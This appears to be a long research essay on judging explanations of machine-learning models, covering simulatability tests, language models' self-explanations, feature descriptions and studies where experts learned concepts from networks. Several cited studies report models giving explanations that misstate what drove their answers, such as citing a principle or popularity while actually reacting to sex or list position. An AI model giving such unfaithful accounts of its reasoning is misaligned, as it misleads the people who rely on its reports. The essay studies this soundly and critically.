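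Much of the benefit of such reasoning seems to come from information about the passage. In another experiment, Hong and Roth had a language model predict one model's answers while reading a different model's reasoning. Its predictions improved 79% to 98% as much as they did when it read the reasoning of the model it was predicting. A student trained on the reasoning could likewise benefit by learning how to find answers in a passage rather than how this particular teacher finds them.

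An explanation may not need to make sense to help a student. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) studied students that learned from a teacher's written reasoning. They improved more when the reasoning came after the answer in the training text than when it came before. When it came after, the students gained about as much if its words were scrambled or if it was reduced to a small set of key words. The scores measured performance on the task, not agreement with the teacher. But scrambled words don't form an argument, so the gains cannot depend on the student following the teacher's reasoning.

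A stricter control would give the comparison student equally helpful hints from another source, such as highlights made by people or taken from a different network that gives the same answers. If the student trained with the teacher's explanations still did better, that would be better evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the teacher.

Researchers could also calculate the gain separately for the reviews the teacher gets wrong, which number 65 in 1,000 for a teacher with 93.5% accuracy. If explanations help a student match the teacher on ten more reviews, the student may just have become a better judge of reviews, but if the teacher was wrong about those ten, the student must have picked up some of its peculiarities. In the BERT experiments, the student that learned from attention must have done this at least occasionally, because it matched the teacher on 95.2% of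 reviews, and a perfect judge would match it on only about 93.5%. But a BERT student with no explanations also reached 94.9% after 8,000 reviews, so a student can learn to repeat a teacher's mistakes from the teacher's answers alone.

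## Predicting the model with an explanation in hand

A simulatability test is quicker than training a student on explanations, because the simulator only has to read the explanation and can consult it while predicting what the model will do. Training a student usually takes hundreds of examples and a new training run for every method researchers compare.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

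In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator is given the output for one input and predicts the output after a change to that input. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a 62-year-old man with chest pain and gives the explanation that chest pain is worrying at his age. In a forward test, the simulator would predict the model's output for another patient, while in a counterfactual test, it would predict the output for the same man with his age changed to 45.

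Hong and Roth write the counterfactual test as two predictions. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's answer, *e* its explanation and *x*′ the changed input. The simulator *P* predicts the answer to *x*′ twice:

without the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

with the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

The gain is the difference in simulation accuracy between the two.

The baseline without explanations matters because many simulators can already do the task. Suppose a model misjudges 100 of 1,000 film reviews, and the simulator judges every review correctly. The simulator will match the model on 900 reviews even with a useless explanation or none. Now suppose an explanation reveals that the model always takes sarcasm literally, which accounts for 30 of its 100 mistakes. The simulator can then match it on 930 reviews, a gain of 3 percentage points. If researchers instead draw half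 the test cases from the model's mistakes, the same explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, a gain five times as large.

### How the tests developed

Both tests come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which proposed them as ways to judge explanations without testing them in a practical application. Its counterfactual task was harder than the later one because people had to say what would need to change in an input for the model to give a different output.

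Hase and Bansal (*Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020) instead asked people to predict the model's answer to an edited input, which is easier to score. They also added the baseline. In their forward test, students saw 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then saw the same examples with explanations and repeated the test. The researchers balanced the cases between correct and incorrect model answers and did not explain the model's answers to the test cases.

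The experiment compared five kinds of explanation with 32 students, some of whom took part twice. LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 points when the model predicted people's incomes from census records. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests. The other 18 comparisons showed no statistically significant change. Chance would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, so this is weak evidence for either method. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them in the counterfactual tests.

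Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for label leakage in tests where each explanation accompanied the very input the simulator had to predict. They counted an explanation as leaking if the simulator could guess the output from the explanation alone. They then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gave the two groups equal weight:

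LAS = ½ (gain when leaking + gain when not leaking)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 80% to 99%, while the other 100 lower it from 80% to 70%. The ordinary gain is 16.1 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is only (19 − 10)/2 = 4.5 points.

The correction made a large difference. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 97% of the explanations written by people leaked. With one model's explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7% of the outputs in this task, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the simulator.

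The measure of leakage is rough, though. An explanation that mentions wooden acting lets a reader guess that a review is negative without stating the verdict, and a simulator choosing among three answers will sometimes guess correctly from nonsense. The leaking group therefore also contains informative explanations and lucky guesses. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, and the adjusted gain had little relation to the ratings.

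Asking about different inputs makes this kind of leakage much less likely. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write about their own answers. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not.

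Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of readers' inferences about the model's answers that were correct, and generality, which is higher when an explanation applies to more varied questions. Precision was only about 80% on yes-or-no questions, and explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, which shows that readers relied on the explanations. However, precision has no baseline without explanations, and a reader who knew the facts might have predicted many of the answers anyway.

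### Language models explaining themselves

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, restored the baseline and adjusted for how much room it leaves. Their normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (*A*ₑ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*ₑ is the simulator's accuracy with explanations and *A*₀ its accuracy without them. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they correct 6 of every 20 errors, and the NSG is 30%. Going from 95% to 96.5% also gives 30%, but this corresponds to only 15 predictions in 1,000, so random variation has a much larger effect on the score.

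The researchers tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest at the time. The models answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For each case, the researchers looked for another real case that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Using real cases avoids impossible combinations of features, and the two-feature limit keeps the new case close enough for the explanation to apply. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the predictions of five other language models.

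Explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models, and from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. The NSG can't reach 100% if a model answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next, but this explains only part of the shortfall. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have given an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using its explanations.

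Some explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. These made up about 6% to 9% of explanations from the larger models and up to 15% from the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. In the income task, such explanations were more common when the new case changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing the criteria that matter for the task and are not generally hiding social bias.

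A sensible explanation from any source may help a simulator, so a gain could arise even if a model's explanation contained no special information about that model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
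|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma models do not write out their reasoning before answering, so their advantage cannot come from rereading it.

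The advantage is real but small. Explanations from another model family achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG of a model's own explanations, so most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could supply. The advantage also doesn't require a model to observe its own computation. The same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so a model that tends to rely heavily on age in a diagnosis may also tend to mention age when explaining it.

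People seem to benefit less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) changed general-knowledge questions in seven ways. Language models made some of the changes, and others followed fixed rules, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds". Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy in predicting the answers by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15.

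Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to a sample of the same questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that draws people away from a correct prediction.

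The language models may have gained more partly because of the scoring. Hong and Roth record how often the language models guessed, and the weaker one was right on only 40.5% of one set of yes-or-no questions before it saw explanations, which suggests that declining to guess counted as an error. If so, explanations could raise the score just by making the simulator more likely to answer. On the sample that people also judged, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so its gain is a poor guide to theirs.

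### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A simulator with knowledge of the task can score well without using the explanations. Poché and colleagues measured this effect in classifiers that sort film reviews, news articles, short biographies and messages expressing emotions. In their simplest test, the simulator got a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's answers. It scored above 0.7 on several datasets, where always giving the correct label would have scored 0.5.

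Half the test cases were the classifier's mistakes, so a score of 0.7 means the simulator reproduced at least 40% of them. The simulator had no information about this particular classifier, so it must have made many of the same errors on its own. This is plausible if the text is ambiguous or the dataset's label is questionable. Oversampling mistakes is therefore a useful precaution, but a simulator can still do well without understanding the classifier.

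Poché and colleagues found that adding explanations changed little. They tested highlighted words, written justifications, and concepts taken from the classifier's activations, with four language models as simulators. For three of the simulators, concepts raised the score by about one to three points, and the other kinds of explanation added less or nothing. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered the score. The simulators' answers with an explanation matched their answers without one in roughly 77% to 90% of cases.

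The content of the explanations seemed to matter surprisingly little. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder produced a concept for dentists that included words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Singular value decomposition produced a concept that included "professor" and "faculty" and counted against the answer "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 0.712 on this set.

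On one collection of film reviews, the simulators agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the test cases, but with the correct labels on more than 90%, even when they had seen only the class names, so they were evidently judging the reviews themselves. Telling the simulators to reproduce another classifier's answers, even when they disagreed, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most in distinguishing similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which the simulators could not easily do on their own. Poché and colleagues call their account a shortcut hypothesis and note that the results do not prove the simulators ignored the explanations.

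One remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0" and the simulator has to work out what the label means, but this can favor empty explanations. Poché and colleagues tested it with a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted class. When the class names were visible, its average score was within 0.2 points of the score with no explanation. When they were hidden, it beat every real method, averaging 2.2 points more than the best of them and 13.8 points more than no explanation.

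The empty explanation did best because it identified Class 0 as "surgeon", and the simulator could then classify the biographies by itself. Hiding the names in the explanations too would not fully solve the problem, since words like "operations" and "scalpel" would also identify the class. A real method could therefore rank highly under hidden names because its words identify the classes well, even if they contain no information about how this classifier differs from any other competent one.

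Poché and colleagues recommend oversampling the classifier's mistakes and including a baseline that leaks only the labels. They also advise using several simulators, preferably capable ones, and reporting the results for each. Researchers should repeat the test with enough random samples for stable estimates and report effect sizes as well as significance. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that the simulator can't solve them from prior knowledge.

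Their own simulators had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. But a stronger simulator can also solve more tasks unaided, so it could take the shortcut more often. This is less of a problem in Mayne and colleagues' tests. Knowing medicine isn't enough to predict how a particular model will weigh a patient's age against a normal blood pressure reading, and their simulators also see the model's answer to a very similar case.

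### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

The tests so far cover ordinary classification, but people often want an explanation because a model has done something odd. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) describes a system that searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code that produces random numbers and has inputs called "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names were apparently the cause.

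Each such experiment supplies a question about whether an edit would change the behaviour, and the answer is already known. The researchers used the experiments to train two language models to explain their own behaviour. The training examples were reports listing the likely causes, the edits that supported them and the explanations the experiments had ruled out.

They then gave the new explanations to five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before training, the models' explanations had not helped any of the simulators. After training, the explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate. The trained models confidently described specific edits but were often wrong about their effects. A strong simulator could already predict many outcomes from the conversation itself, so a false detail could make its predictions worse. The researchers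 add that weak simulators may fail to use a largely correct explanation.

The training did have some benefit outside this test. In another experiment, the researchers planted hints, such as a user's opinion, in questions and asked the models to explain their answers. After training, the larger model correctly attributed its answer to the hint, or correctly left the hint out, in 68% of cases, up from 59%. The smaller model did not improve.

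This study's findings on self-knowledge also differ from Mayne and colleagues'. The researchers trained two models of similar size to predict the effects of edits, once on data about themselves and once on the same amount of data about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The two studies could both be correct, because these models learned to predict from examples, whereas Mayne and colleagues' models wrote explanations without special training. Still, this study tested a more varied set of behaviours and found no advantage from self-knowledge, which is a reason not to assume that models generally have one.

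### Scoring descriptions of neurons and features

Simulation can also test a description of something inside the network, in which case the simulator predicts an activation instead of the model's answer. In the version that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, a language model receives passages that activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. A simulator given only this description estimates the neuron's activation at each word of other passages. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations.

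Suppose a neuron is described as "words about money", and its activations for "the", "river", "bank" and "loan" are 0, 0, 4 and 8. A simulator that guesses 0, 0, 5 and 9 gets a correlation of 0.998. One that guesses 0, 6, 6 and 0, perhaps because it was given the description "words about rivers", gets −0.30. Doubling every guess would not change the score, because correlation ignores scale.

A common version of this test, which takes less compute, gives a language model the description and a set of passages and asks which passages activate the feature. The result depends on which non-activating passages are included. If a feature responds only to tennis, the description "sport" will work perfectly when the other passages are about cooking and law, but badly when they are about football. This is why Lamsiyah and colleagues want a description to exclude near misses as well as predict activating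 inputs.

These scores test the description claim more directly than any test that asks for the model's answer, because predictions are graded against the activation itself. They do not test whether the model uses the feature, and Korznikov and colleagues found that automated scores can be high even for directions that training has barely shaped.

A natural-sounding description may be less useful than a crude one. Poché and colleagues compared two ways of describing a concept, by listing the words that activated it most strongly or by using a label written by a language model. The lists led to significantly better predictions of the classifier's answers in five of six kinds of prompt.

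Feature descriptions have so far helped little in predicting unexpected behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* let Claude Opus 4.8 consult descriptions of the sparse autoencoder features active at chosen points in a conversation, but Opus predicted the effects of edits no better than it did from the conversation alone. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders did not help either, and neither did replacing Opus as the simulator with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

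The tools usually identified both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but very rarely connected them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Knowing that a model encodes "parameter names" and "number range" isn't enough to predict that renaming the parameters will correct the range. An explanation can therefore accurately describe what the activations encode and still produce no gain on this test.

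### Behaviour and mechanism

A positive gain shows that an explanation helped this simulator predict the model on these cases. If the baseline is fair and the explanation did not leak the answers, the explanation must have supplied information about the model's behaviour that the simulator lacked or had not used. Such information can be valuable in itself. For example, a doctor who knows that a model becomes unreliable for patients under 40 can act on that without knowing anything about its activations.

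Counterfactual tests also reveal more about causes than forward tests do. In another case from *Would this change your answer?*, a model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first one listed. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. A forward test on lists that always began with this show would have supported that explanation. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

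Such an experiment shows that the model's output depends on a property of the input. The network must then carry some information about that property from input to output, which supports a weak form of the presence and use claims. This support comes from the change in the model's answer, while the simulator's success shows only that the explanation conveyed the dependence. Neither result identifies which activations carry the information, so they cannot confirm that a particular concept vector does.

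Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. This definition makes faithfulness measurable, and they argue that it captures the main way people benefit from explanations. Others, including Chen and colleagues, use the word to mean agreement with the model's own decision process. This is a different requirement because, as Hong and Roth say, an explanation can improve predictions even if the model made it up after making its decision.

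An explanation can also earn a perfect score and be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose a network decides whether whole numbers are divisible by 9, and its stated method is to add up the digits and check whether the sum is divisible by 9. A simulator following this explanation would predict every correct answer, including after any change to the number. The network might instead do long division and track the remainder. The two methods always agree, so no test number could distinguish them as long as the network makes no mistakes. To tell which one it uses, researchers would have to look for the digit sum in the activations, change it and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

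## What people learn from a model's concepts

In a simulatability test, the simulator can consult the explanation while it predicts. Someone who has learned a concept should be able to apply it without the explanation or the model. Researchers have tested whether experts can do this with concepts taken from neural networks that play chess, predict the course of bowel cancer, or classify photographs of the retina.

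### Aided performance and retained learning

Most studies of people working with AI don't measure human uplift. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs, first alone, then with a network's verdict and confidence, and finally with boxes around up to 12 regions that contributed most to the verdict. This comparison shows how well doctors perform with the network's help. Measuring uplift would have required another round with new photographs and no network.

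Aided performance and uplift can differ a great deal. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of photographs correctly and a network classifies 90% correctly. If the doctor adopts all the network's answers, the doctor scores 90% with its help but still 75% without it, so there is no uplift. A second doctor who also starts at 75% might question the network's answers and score only 85% with its help, but then reach 82% alone, an uplift of 7 percentage points.

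*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies in which people worked with AI systems. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants which answers were correct. Only 10 studies gave this feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally.

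Berger and colleagues compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. When people received explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they received both, it did 0.30 better, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. The studies differed in many other ways, so feedback may not have caused the difference. Feedback can also teach people when to trust the AI, which helps only while they have the AI, so these results don't show whether anyone got better at the task itself.

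### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues filtered AlphaZero's concepts for teachability and novelty, then taught 13 of them to four grandmasters who had held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a review on the chess site Lichess, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous.

Each player studied three or four concepts in three phases. The players first chose moves in four puzzles per concept, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally chose moves in four new puzzles per concept. The researchers never told them which puzzles belonged together or described a concept in words, so the players had to find the common ideas among 12 or 16 positions themselves.

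| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal article gives the fourth player's later score as 7 of 15, but it also reports a gain of 6 points, which fits 7 of 16. With 15 puzzles, the overall score after the lesson would be 47% instead of 46%.

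The overall gain is 21 percentage points. If the puzzles are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two proportions *p* and *q*, each based on *n* puzzles, is

√[ ( *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) ) / *n* ]

With *p* = 0.25, *q* = 0.46 and *n* = 52, the standard error is about 9 points. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 39 points, so the gain could be very large or almost nothing. One player accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. Without that player, the gain is 15 points and the interval runs from about −6 to 36. Leaving out the player who improved most is a harsh test, but it shows how much the result depends on one person.

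When Schut and colleagues analysed the results by concept, scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The number of solved puzzles can only change by whole numbers, and the least varied changes that fit the published results are five gains of two, three gains of one and two losses of one. These would give a standard error of 0.32. The average gain would still be statistically significant, but the count of rises and falls is less convincing, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

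Players also got different puzzles before and after the lesson. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles randomly, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but one set can easily be harder by chance. Suppose a player can already solve four of a concept's eight puzzles and learns nothing from the lesson. In 24% of random splits, the player will still solve at least two more puzzles after the lesson than before.

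Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the particular concepts. The study had no control group that practiced on other AlphaZero puzzles. Someone who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions knows that the natural move is often wrong and may look further in the next dozen positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players routinely search for hidden ideas anyway. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of any improvement came from looking further. When Pruthi and colleagues included one in their study of film reviews, their crowdworkers did no better with real explanations than with random highlights.

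Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have added a comparison without any extra lessons by testing each player, before and after the lessons, on some of the concepts another player was studying. If the players improved just as much on those, the gain would probably come from general familiarity with AlphaZero's style. A larger gain on their own concepts would be much better evidence that they had learned something specific to those concepts.

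### Knowing an idea and finding the move

An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move, and a player can miss that move for reasons other than lacking the concept. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn attack, then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That trade leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it is on h7.

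Schut and colleagues say that provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is a familiar idea, but they consider AlphaZero's use of it here potentially new. The Lichess review suggests that people often know the relevant idea but miss a critical move later in the line, or find it hard to weigh one idea against another. On this view, the grandmaster may have failed because AlphaZero calculates better. The first premise of the argument from teaching, that the learner lacked the concept, would then be false.

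A correct move is also ambiguous. A player might choose the bishop move after seeing the whole plan, or because the previous solutions had looked equally odd. The players' written comments show some of the reasoning behind their moves. One grandmaster explained how AlphaZero's queen move in another puzzle prevented a knight move, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance that was "not natural". This comment shows that the player understood the plan in that position. It is harder to tell whether the player also grasped what the position shared with the other puzzles, because Schut and colleagues say the common element may not be immediately clear.

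The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. Schut and colleagues tried to clarify the concept's meaning by comparing its vector with those of known concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links are a starting point for a description, but the grandmasters' scores don't test whether the description is right. The article reports no later test, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasted or whether it helped the players in their games.

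### Pathologists and the tumour–fat feature

In bowel cancer, researchers can compare what people have learned with patients' outcomes. Wulczyn and colleagues grouped image patches and found clusters of tumour cells next to fat, which are known as the tumour adipose feature.

Annotators identified the feature with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy. The feature also predicted survival well by itself, as measured by AUC, which is roughly the chance that a patient who died of the cancer within five years has a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Among 1,239 patients, the computer-measured amount of the feature had an AUC of 0.661, compared with 0.698 for the whole survival network. Among 738 more recent patients, the figures were 0.682 and 0.686.

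All these patients came from one institution in Graz, Austria. L'Imperio and colleagues then tested the feature on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied the example patches, discussed them and practised on local cases. Without knowing the patients' outcomes, they then examined every tumour slide through a microscope and graded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

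The pathologists first graded the cases separately and agreed on the exact grade in 72% of them. On whether the feature was widespread, they agreed in 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most tumours did not have widespread contact. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

L'Imperio and colleagues report a κ of 0.69 between two pathologists for widespread cases, which implies that the two would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. Pathologists often agree less on established features. For the invasion of small vessels by tumour cells, the paper cites κ values of 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides. However, the two pathologists had trained together, and others who learned only from the patches might agree less.

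The researchers compared death rates using hazard ratios, where 2 means one group dies at twice the rate of the other. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the feature in several places or throughout the tumour died at 1.55 times the rate of the rest (95% interval 1.07 to 2.25). The ratio was 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) for widespread cases compared with cases without the feature, and still 1.79 after further adjustment for age, tumour grade and other known factors.

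Most of this risk seems to come from patients in whom the feature was widespread. The ratio was 0.91 for patients with the feature in one place and 1.00 for those with it in several places. L'Imperio and colleagues describe the risk as increasing with quantity, but a threshold would fit these figures just as well. The two middle groups had only 26 and 31 patients, too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

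The evidence is also less certain for deaths from the cancer itself, because there were only 36. The ratio for the planned comparison was 1.86, but its interval (0.95 to 3.62) includes 1, which would mean no effect. For widespread cases, the ratio was 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70).

This study shows that people can learn the feature from examples and use it without the network. It does not strictly measure uplift, because the pathologists had no score before their lessons. A direct test would have them predict patients' survival from slides before and after learning the feature, with new slides the second time. The adjustment for known risk factors partly makes up for the missing baseline, because it shows that the feature adds information to what pathologists already record.

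### The same feature without a network

Pathologists working without a network described nearly the same pattern, and published it in the same year as the network-derived feature. They called it SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* defines it in bowel cancer as at least five tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. The minimum of five separates it from tumour budding, an established risk factor that consists of single cells and clusters of up to four.

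Reitsam and colleagues compared the two in 2024 and found them strikingly similar, although not all the network's patches showed direct contact. This overlap makes it much less likely that the feature was an accident of the Graz slides or the grouping method. Their later analysis of almost 6,000 patients also supports direct contact, although they note that every study it included looked back at old cases.

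The overlap also weakens any claim that the network learned something people could not have found without it. The feature was new to most pathologists, and the network helped one group find it, but another group found nearly the same feature by looking through a microscope.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

Networks can often predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, although eye doctors knew of no signs to look for. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a network trained on almost 85,000 photographs reached an AUC of 0.93. The ability has little practical use, since doctors usually know a patient's sex, but it provides a convenient test of whether people can learn something new from a network.

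Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on a much smaller collection and obtained AUCs of 0.658 and 0.728 on two sets of test photographs. To find clues to how it told the sexes apart, they used saliency maps, which highlighted the regions that contributed most to its answers. They also altered photographs to make the network classify them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick structures resembling blood vessels, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, became more prominent.

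The researchers turned these impressions into 14 measurable hypotheses, such as longer vessels and a larger optic disc in men. They tested them on 100 new photographs and found a significant difference for nine. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests, and confirmed five. The table shows those five and optic disc area, which was significant only in the first test. Effect sizes are the differences between men and women, measured in standard deviations.

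| Feature in men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More vessel nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quadrant nearer the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |

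The effects shrank considerably, as expected when researchers select the best results from a small sample. The AlphaZero study lacked fresh data for checking its selected concepts. Delavari and colleagues had such data, which makes their five features more credible.

Some doubt remains. The corrected p-values for vessel length and coverage were 0.045 and 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 500 photographs came from only 367 patients, so some patients contributed more than one. A person's two eyes tend to be alike, and if the tests treated the photographs as independent, the p-values would be too small. The five results are also not independent of one another, since a retina with more branches usually has more nodes and a greater total vessel length.

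The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw one male and one female retina and had to pick the male one. They did 100 trials before a lesson of about 15 minutes and another 100 after it, all without feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the others' rose from 52.0% to 66.2%. Both groups started near chance, so there is better evidence than in the chess study that they lacked the knowledge beforehand.

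Years of experience with retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with earlier research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, which professionals take years to master. Beginners who were given one clear feature to look for quickly performed as well as the professionals. Finding the right feature may be the hard part, in which case a network could be useful even if the features it finds are simple.

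Participants first saw a short presentation on the features, then practised on 50 pairs with feedback after each choice. They might, however, have learned a good deal from the feedback alone. If a control group had received only the practice and reached 60%, the presentation would account for about 6 of the 14 points gained. A second control group could have received the same practice with a presentation on false features. The study had neither group, so it shows that the lesson worked but not how much the network's features contributed.

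During practice, the ophthalmologists averaged 74.3% and the other participants 80.2%, but both groups fell to about 66% in the final test. Delavari and colleagues suggest that some of the learning may not have lasted into that test. The practice pairs may also have been easier. In either case, the practice scores would have been a poor measure of what people could do alone. The paper reports no test on a later day.

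The participants' final scores were close to the network's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random male photograph a higher "male" score than a random female one. This measures performance on the same task the participants had. The researchers say the result is consistent with people having adopted all the knowledge extracted from the network. But similar scores can come from different knowledge. The network might rely on the colour of the optic disc and the participants on the number of vessels, and both could be right 66% of the time. Checking whether they made mistakes on the same pairs would give a better indication of whether they used the same knowledge.

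### Where the correct answers come from

The retinal study scored participants' answers against the patients' sex. If it had scored them against the network's answers, which were often wrong, a participant who had learned the network's mistakes would have scored higher than one who had learned only real differences between men's and women's eyes. The high score would have been good evidence about the network's behaviour, but not about how men's and women's eyes differ.

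Like an answer key, the deaths in Monza did not depend on any network's output. If the tumour–fat feature had reflected only a peculiarity of the Graz slides, the pathologists could have learned to recognise it perfectly and still found a hazard ratio near 1. An outside outcome can therefore contradict the pattern claim even when the teaching succeeds. The survival result does not show that contact with fat causes the deaths, since a more aggressive tumour could cause both, but the pattern claim is only that the regularity exists.

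In chess, AlphaZero's move is a more reasonable answer key, but players still get no credit for an equally good alternative. Researchers could reduce this problem by having another strong engine evaluate each player's move. They could also have the players play out each position against an engine before and after the lessons and compare the results. This would show whether the players had become better at handling such positions or had only learned to predict AlphaZero.

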